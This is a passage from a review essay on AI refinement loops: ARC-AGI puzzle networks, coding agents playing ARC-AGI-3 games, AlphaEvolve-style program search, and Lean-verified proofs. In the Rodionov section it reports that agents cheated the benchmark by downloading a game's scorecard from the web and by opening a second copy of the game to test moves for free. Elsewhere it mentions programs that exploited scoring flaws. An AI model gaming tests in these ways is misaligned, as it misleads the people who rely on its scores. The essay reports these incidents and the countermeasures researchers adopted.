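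Recursion may not be necessary for ARC either. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* uses an ordinary eight-layer transformer that runs through its layers once per generated token. It trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card and matched TRM's score. Removing the vector that identifies each puzzle and replacing the three-dimensional coding of cell positions with a one-dimensional one each lowered the score to 24%. The way the network represents a puzzle therefore seems to matter much more than recursion. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version that learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, as CompressARC does. The later version dropped this, and its developer found that restoring it made little difference.

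The table shows how these networks compare. The ARC-AGI-1 results are for the public evaluation tasks.

| Network | How it learns the test puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Each puzzle alone | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | All together | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Eight-layer transformer | All together | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | All together | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| 50-million-parameter transformer | Test-time training after earlier training | 47.75% | – |
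| STRM | All together | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | All together | 53.8% (one attempt) | 16.0% (one attempt) |

STRM's lead over TRM on ARC-AGI-2 is less than one puzzle out of 120. Glass and colleagues compared their ARC results with TRM's published scores but had changed other parts of the training, so the 5.4-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 may not come entirely from the simpler state. The Universal Reasoning Model, a plain transformer run in a loop, has twice as many layers as TRM and was trained for twice as long.

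HRM scored 41% on public tasks but 32% on hidden ones, which is a reason to read the other public scores cautiously. On ARC-AGI-2, even the best of these networks scores far below the 33% reached by the improved NVARC, which starts from a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters.

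## Agents that write and test a model of an unknown environment

Networks trained from scratch kept improving in the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's coding agents scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. Coding agents write and test programs, as Berman's and Poetiq's systems do, but they make most of the decisions about the search themselves, such as which programs to revise and when to stop. In Berman's and Poetiq's systems, an engineer made those decisions beforehand.

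### Coding agents on static puzzles

A coding agent can create files and run commands in a workspace, and it chooses its next step after each output. On a grid puzzle, it might write a script that lists the shapes in each grid, test part of an idea on one demonstration pair, or delete a program and start over. It still proposes, tests and revises, but no outside script fixes the order of these steps, with the drawback that the agent can skip testing.

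Symbolica, a company that makes software for such agents, measured what this freedom adds. Its agents can run code and start sub-agents for parts of a puzzle, passing on only the information each one needs. The model decides whether to delegate at all. Symbolica (2026) compared these agents with the same models' plain chains of thought on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks:

| Model | Chain of thought | Agent | Failures removed |
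|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% |

The gain falls from 21 points to 6 as the models improve, but the share of failures that the agent removes hardly changes. Imbue's harness, by contrast, removed a larger share of failures when the models were better.

The contest's limits are tight for agents like Frieder's. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that a 27-billion-parameter model can generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in the twelve hours allowed, enough for one long attempt at each input but not two. Frieder used a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need about 350 gigabytes, but the four permitted graphics processors have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder therefore removed some of the model's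 specialised subnetworks, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to behave like the original.

It isn't clear how much of the 87.22% comes from letting the agents choose their own steps, because Frieder also trained the model on records of its own sessions, and one of the selected entries used weights from reinforcement learning.

ARC Prize announced the contest results on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second in that contest and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. According to Faisal, the foundation is ending this contest format, and anyone can download the winning systems and run them offline.

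### How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it scores players

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to collect the kind of evidence that a static puzzle provides at the start. The player sees a frame of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so there is no time pressure. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

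The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make the games different from one another. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. An agent that has mastered one game should therefore have little code it can reuse in the next.

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the player takes. If people need *h* actions for level *ℓ* and the player completes it in *a*, the level scores

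$$S_\ell = \min\left(1, \frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2$$

and an unfinished level scores 0. A game's score is an average in which later levels count for more:

$$S_{\text{game}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}$$

Suppose an agent plays a six-level game, takes as many actions as people do on the first three levels and twice as many on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. The fourth level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, so the game scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or 33%. An agent that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%. The overall score is the average over games.

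Scoring counts only actions in the game, not reasoning or running code, so an agent can try a million moves in a simulation without losing points, as long as it can build the simulation from a small number of real moves.

The human figure *h* comes from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize defines it as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. A score of 100% is therefore much better than typical human play. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

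The benchmark has 25 public games, which the foundation describes as an easier demonstration set, as well as semi-private and private games. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so scores from different sets aren't directly comparable. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

### An executable world model, step by step

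One way to save actions is to write the rules of the game as a program and plan with the program. Such a program is called an executable world model. Here is an invented game with one row of seven cells and two keys, left and right. The agent presses a few keys and records what happens:

```
Action     Recorded frame      First model's prediction
(start)    7 0 2 0 5 0 9
right      7 0 0 2 5 0 9       7 0 0 2 5 0 9
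right      7 0 0 2 5 0 9       7 0 0 2 5 0 9
left       7 0 2 0 5 0 9       7 0 2 0 5 0 9
left       7 2 0 0 5 0 9       7 2 0 0 5 0 9
left       2 0 0 0 0 0 9       2 0 0 0 5 0 9
```

After two actions, it looks as though the keys move the 2 and the 5 is a wall. The agent writes this down as a function that takes a frame and a key press and returns the next frame. The function correctly predicts the next two frames, but on the fifth action the wall disappears, which the function didn't predict. The agent adds two lines:

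```python
def step(row, move):                 # move: -1 for left, +1 for right
    row = list(row)
    here = row.index(2)
    there = here + move
    if there not in range(len(row)) or row[there] == 5:
        return row                   # the edge or the wall stops the 2
    if row[there] == 7:                            # added after the mismatch
        row = [0 if c == 5 else c for c in row]    # added after the mismatch
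    row[here] = 0
    row[there] = 2
    return row
```

The agent then replays all five recorded actions through the new function, starting from the first frame, and compares every predicted frame with the real one. This check requires no further actions in the game, and it catches repairs that fix the latest mismatch but break an earlier prediction.

Now the agent can plan. Nobody has told it the goal, but the 9 is the only coloured cell it can't yet explain, so reaching the 9 is a sensible guess. A search through the function shows that six moves to the right will reach it. The agent makes the moves one at a time and checks each frame against the prediction, so it can stop if the model is wrong. If the guess about the goal is correct, the agent finishes the level in 11 actions. If people need 10, it scores (10/11)², or 83%, on the level.

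The recorded history serves the same purpose as the demonstration pairs in a static puzzle and has the same weakness, because a wrong program can fit it. The wall may have disappeared because the 2 touched the 7, because it reached the left edge, or because five actions had passed. All three rules fit the record and lead to the same successful plan, so the agent can't tell which is right by finishing the level. It may find out on the next level if, for example, the 7 is in the middle of the row. In an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play, some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones. Unlike a solver of static puzzles, though, an agent in a game can use a few actions to test which rule is right.

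### Rodionov's first agent

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent around this cycle using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent starts with templates for the game's rules, for reading and drawing frames, and for a planner, and fills them in as it plays. One supplied program replays past attempts through the model. Another carries out a plan in the real game and stops at the first wrong prediction. A simple controller outside the agent restarts lost levels and regularly prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. In theory, a simpler program is more likely to work on the next level. MADIL and CompressARC rely on the same argument for short descriptions.

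The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12% on average, and 8 with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29%. It started each game with an empty workspace and was allowed one playthrough. The results varied widely between games. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game, compared with 57.80% for GPT-5.5, and completed seven levels of another, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

Agents that choose their own steps can take unintended shortcuts. While checking runs from earlier versions, Rodionov found one in which the agent appears to have searched the web and downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game it was playing. In another, the agent seems to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. A second copy serves as a perfect world model that the agent doesn't have to write. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, hid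 the names of the games and the benchmark, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies. Simpler agents with fewer constraints had been more likely to use such shortcuts.

### Whether the agent needs the code, the simplifying and the replay

The first agent combined several techniques, so its score doesn't reveal which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

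- The textual version has to describe the game's rules in a text file.
- The executable version also has to maintain a program for the rules and a planner, in any form it chooses.
- The simplification version also receives regular prompts to simplify its program.
- The verification version also gets a fixed layout for the program and a set of checking tools, which replay every recorded attempt and require all 4,096 cells of each settled frame to match.

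All four can write and run Python whenever they want. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to require a permanent, working model of the game, rather than whether it helps to have code. Each version played all 25 public games once at each setting. The last column compares token use, weighted by price:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Cost of verification relative to textual |
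|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.3 times |

The model and its effort setting affected the score most. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 at the weakest setting to 73 at the strongest, while the best and worst versions at any one setting differed by 5 to 14 points.

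Requiring a program didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels, perhaps because writing a simulator took effort away from playing. Simplifying helped at every setting except the weakest. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting at that setting may have disrupted a model of the game that the agent hadn't yet got right.

The verification version ranked first at every setting. It also received templates and other tools, and no version had replay without simplification, so the result isn't clear evidence that replay itself helped.

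Some of the margins are also too small to trust. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on one six-level game, the formula's score for completing only the first level (1/21), while the simplification version scored 100. If the verification version had also scored 100, its average would have been 78.6 instead of 74.8. One game can therefore move an average by nearly 4 points, which is more than the verification version's lead over either the textual or the simplification version at that setting.

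Rodionov calls such failures tunnel vision. In one run, excluded from the results because the computer restarted partway through, an agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of a game where people need 61. The scoring formula gives 0.4% of the level's credit for that. The agent had accurate records of everything it tried but kept working from the wrong idea, as language models do when they patch a program built on a misreading. In Rodionov's later version, when an agent lost a level after many actions, the controller prompted it to look for overlooked evidence and try a different plan. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.78 to 82.01, though a faster connection to the game may have contributed.

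With GPT-5.6 Sol, the requirements made even less difference. At the maximum effort setting, the textual version completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97. The verification version scored 98.77 but cost more than three times as much. The textual version took 10,111 actions in total, 41% fewer than the human figure of 17,135.

### One model in six harnesses

Several other groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema. The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as which of them form an object and which properties of the object matter. It then writes a program for how those objects change, tests the program against the history, and plans with it. Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with two Claude models. These scores are helped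 by reruns, since any game scoring below 80 gets a second run, with a stronger model or at higher effort, and the better result counts. Rodionov never reran single games, on the grounds that replacing only some runs can inflate an average.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) tests how much of an elaborate harness is necessary. DreamTeam, an earlier system from the same developers, had six specialised agents that shared an executable world model. It used 1,821 lines of instructions for the agents' roles and 4,690 lines of code to check the model against past observations. The new version has a single agent and 50 lines of instructions. The agent must write down what it expects to happen whenever it submits a batch of moves, so each batch tests its understanding of the game.

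| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize, standard | 13.3% |
| OpenAI, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov, textual | 95.97% |
| Rodionov, verification | 98.77% |

The largest jump, from 38.3% to 85.1%, comes when the harness first lets the model run code and keep files. Rodionov's textual version had both tools. Its high score suggests that a strong agent with these tools can decide for itself when a simulation is worth writing, but it isn't evidence that an agent can do without code.

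GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so it may have seen them in training. Rodionov's agents were not told which benchmark they were playing, but a model could still recognise a game by sight. Memory of the games can't fully explain the high scores, because the same model scored only 13.3% in the standard harness. Still, the scores might not carry over to games it had never seen.

NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the two figures appear to come from different sets of games. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches the model's 30.16% on the semi-private games, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The harness clearly helped a great deal, but the gain was less than 70 points if the model alone scored above 30% on the public games.

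### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI's two settings concern memory. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and its short notes about them, but not the ideas and plans that led to those moves. In the invented game, it might work out that touching the 7 removes the wall, press a key, and then have to work it out again. Retained reasoning keeps these earlier thoughts in the conversation.

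The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. People need an average of 94 actions per level in Rodionov's figures (17,135 actions over 183 levels), so on a typical level the harness would have dropped the model's first experiments well before the model finished. With OpenAI's other setting, compaction, the model summarises a conversation that gets too long and continues from the summary.

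Together, the settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth, since the model no longer had to reinterpret the game at every move. OpenAI does not report separate scores for the two settings.

A summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the contest's prize for the best paper, instead built a system that keeps the complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code.

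OpenAI's result led to a dispute about fair testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, should remain prohibited. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer. He accepted that companies might then be tested under different conditions, provided they clearly report the settings and costs. The headline's claim was premature because OpenAI's 38.3% was for the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% was for the semi-private ones.

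### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in its standard harness, which keeps the notes the model selects, and in the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. The costs are for the whole set of games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
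| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with the maximum. If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to retain, so the gain of 61.5 points there probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its notes, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't test this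 explanation.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it is fairer to compare it with 62.7% than with Astra's 99.9%, as many news reports did. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still an eightfold improvement within two months.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

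Astra's notes in the standard harness record its understanding of each game in a shorthand it made up for that game. One line might give the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Another might list, in order, which mechanisms to extend or retract and by how much. These notes are a world model in the same sense as in the invented game above, except that Astra works out the consequences itself instead of running a program.

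ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. Rodionov's verification version had to be told to maintain a rule program, a planner and a replay check, but Astra built much the same set on its own.

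Astra's scores strengthen Rodionov's finding that a strong model doesn't need these techniques imposed on it. Rodionov's evidence came from public games that the model might have seen in training, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize hasn't published.

### The standings in December 2026

By December, several companies' models had scores close to 100%. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For models in both sources, that score matches Faisal's figure with the provider's adapter, so the listed scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon probably also used the provider's adapter.

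| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

The models' ranking depends on the harness, the software each model runs in. Claude Fable 5.2 leads when all models use the same minimal harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each uses its own company's harness. Claude's score differs by 16.5 points between the two conditions and Gemini 4 Argon's by almost 48, so some models rely much more than others on the memory features they were built to use.

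Smaller models are still far behind on the games, even those that do well on static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. To do well on the games, a model evidently needs to infer rules from examples and also decide what to try, keep track of what it has learned and work out what the goal is.

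The contest entries, which play hidden games offline on a single graphics processor, show how much good software can help an open-weight model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system that helps the model pick out objects in the grid before it plans. The system scored 16.53%, 13.7 times the score of the Duck, a harness that had won Tufa Labs the contest's first interim prize. The Duck's score was therefore about 1.2%.

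Frieder's agents reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard within nine hours. They try short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which they can reread when the conversation becomes too long. These files fall somewhere between Rodionov's textual and executable versions. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, although one entry switched after six hours to a version Frieder had trained beforehand. Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% was close to the 72.44% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, though the two played different sets of games. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

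## Refinement loops on open problems in mathematics and science

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a refinement loop needs a way to test its attempts without a known answer. In contrast, an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game finds out when it has completed a level, and the designer of a static puzzle knows the right grid. On an open problem, the loop can try to raise a score if people can measure how good a solution is, or keep writing arguments until a checker accepts one if they want a proof.

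### A score with no known maximum

Suppose we want to fit circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. For two circles, the whole test is short:

```python
from itertools import combinations
from math import hypot

def evaluate(circles):                       # each circle is (x, y, r)
    if len(circles) != 2:
        return 0
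    for x, y, r in circles:
        if r < 0 or min(x, y, 1 - x, 1 - y) < r:
            return 0                         # sticks out of the square
    for (x1, y1, r1), (x2, y2, r2) in combinations(circles, 2):
        if hypot(x1 - x2, y1 - y2) < r1 + r2:
            return 0                         # the circles overlap
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

Two circles of radius 0.25, side by side, score 0.5. In opposite corners, each can have a radius of 0.29, which raises the score to 0.58. The function confirms the improvement without containing the best arrangement. It must check every constraint of the problem, though, because without the first check a loop could score higher by adding circles.

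A search can find better and better arrangements of 26 circles in a square, a common test for these systems, but its scores can't show that it has found the best one. That requires a proof, which for two circles takes only a little geometry. If the radii add up to *s*, the centres must be at least *s* apart, and the square leaves room for them to be at most √2(1 − *s*) apart, so *s* can't exceed 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

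### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved programs that construct mathematical objects. It changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines at most, gave its language model little besides earlier solutions, and needed millions of samples from the model. Larger models didn't improve its results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. It uses much stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch had to test each program within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can run a test for hours on many.

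The user writes the evaluator, a function that turns a candidate into one or more scores, and a complete but possibly crude starting program. Markers in the code show which parts the system may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with several others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
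3. Have a language model propose edits. Each edit quotes a piece of the parent's code exactly and gives its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database.

The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to occasionally produce better ones. The evaluator can start with easy tests and run those that need more compute only on programs that pass.

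As in any evolutionary search, the database has to keep more than the current best programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions separate islands and MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each type.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 by 4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The method also works on matrices made of smaller matrices,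 so the relative reduction grows with matrix size. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, applying the method at six levels would take (48/49)⁶ ≈ 88% as many multiplications as Strassen's.

### One bound, before and after

In another of the problems, much depends on the people who set it up. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. For functions of a certain kind that start out negative, the two can't both become nonnegative and stay that way too early, and the problem is to find the exact limit on how early they can. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on that limit, so a program can search for functions that give smaller upper bounds.

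The best bound had been 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached the same 0.3521 with three other search methods for $20 each. They then rewrote the problem by hand to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the new formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482, again for $20 each, which lowered the bound about 20 times as much as search had with the original formulation.

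AlphaEvolve doesn't make that sort of change itself, because the evaluator is fixed before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. In Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer likewise supplies the evaluator. The system has become useful well outside mathematics where people can write a good evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, credits it with helping a neural network find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, up from 14%, and with cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The report doesn't compare these results with those of a simpler search.

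### Simpler search at equal cost

Gideoni and colleagues did make that comparison, on nine of the mathematical problems. Their main opponent was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. One of their simple methods asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Each method had $20 per problem. These are five of the nine results:

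| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
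| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of the nine problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the batch method did so on six. So showing the model earlier programs seems to help a little, even when they aren't chosen by score. The ranking is uncertain because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. AlphaEvolve's figures come from an unknown and probably much larger budget, but its lead on the sphere problem is far too big to dismiss.

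Gains from hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for gains from a better search. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles suggests, among other things, placing larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that contained little such advice.

Comparing methods by programs instead of tokens also overstates evolution's advantage. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 recorded runs on five tasks with three evolutionary methods. Evolution used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling to produce the same number of programs. With tokens matched and programs that exploited scoring flaws removed, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method.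 It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the same task.

These results are less favourable to revision than those on ARC puzzles, where SOAR's search scored 6 to 12 points higher when half its samples were revisions. The feedback may explain part of the difference, because a list of wrong cells shows the model what to repair, while a score of 2.632 doesn't show which circle to move.

Newer systems continue to improve the search itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine under matched budgets. But those two systems are also evolutionary, so the comparison doesn't show whether evolution is worth the resources it uses.

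### Proofs, critics and Lean

A general theorem needs a proof, unlike a better packing, which can be checked directly. In a generator-verifier loop for proofs, a model writes an argument, a verifier looks for mistakes, and the model revises. The verifier can be another language model, which can read ordinary mathematical prose but also makes mistakes.

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks. Here is a proof that the order of addition doesn't matter for whole numbers, with a mistake in it:

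```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  rfl
```

`rfl` works only if the two sides are equal by definition, which they aren't for arbitrary *a* and *b*. Lean rejects the step and shows the equation that still needs a proof. If the model replaces `rfl` with `exact Nat.add_comm a b`, which cites a theorem from Lean's library, Lean accepts the proof. Much like the derivation trees Qiu and colleagues used for Prolog, the error message shows where the argument fails. It doesn't show whether the overall plan can work.

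A loop can submit a million bad proofs to Lean without making it more likely that Lean accepts a false theorem, whereas a test on three demonstration pairs becomes less reliable as the search grows.

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, but adds that experts still need to check what the formal theorem states. For example, Fermat's last theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone formalised it but forgot the word "positive", Lean would accept a refutation, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

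A formal proof may also cover only part of an announced result. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

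### How the proofs of 2026 came about

On October 6, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model and sets out a procedure for revising the papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted, including full solutions to 63% of the 372. Each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

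The repairs show that there was revision after publication. It is harder to establish how much came before, because only ten of the results include the prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts. For the rest, we can't tell whether a proof came out right on the first try or after many failures.

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, came 12 days later. Roughly, the conjecture holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at the worst moment. OpenAI had the AI-generated proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement. The proof's key idea was a new auxiliary differential equation.

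Lean was therefore used after the model had an argument. It established that the proof was correct, but this timeline is no evidence that Lean's error messages led the model to the new equation. The model may well have drafted and rejected other approaches in its chain of thought, but we can't tell from the dates.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from the usual estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of working with Claude. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude then made tens of suggestions that astonished him. One was to use a chain of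 constructions called theta lifts, with length √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*.

His timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends about six weeks later, on November 16, when he and Claude had a proof of the generalised hypothesis. He describes a person and a model building on each other's proposals, with the person choosing the direction at an important point. This is refinement in a broad sense, but it differs a good deal from AlphaEvolve's automatic cycle. His remarks don't show how often either of them had to discard a step.

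The checking of the proof is much better documented than its discovery. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the Lean proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that by the day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization had also backed the proof for the classical hypothesis. It is harder to learn from the proof why the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considered it unreadable. Lean tests whether a proof is valid, so a loop that aims only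 to pass Lean's check won't necessarily make the proof clear.

### Inventing a training method

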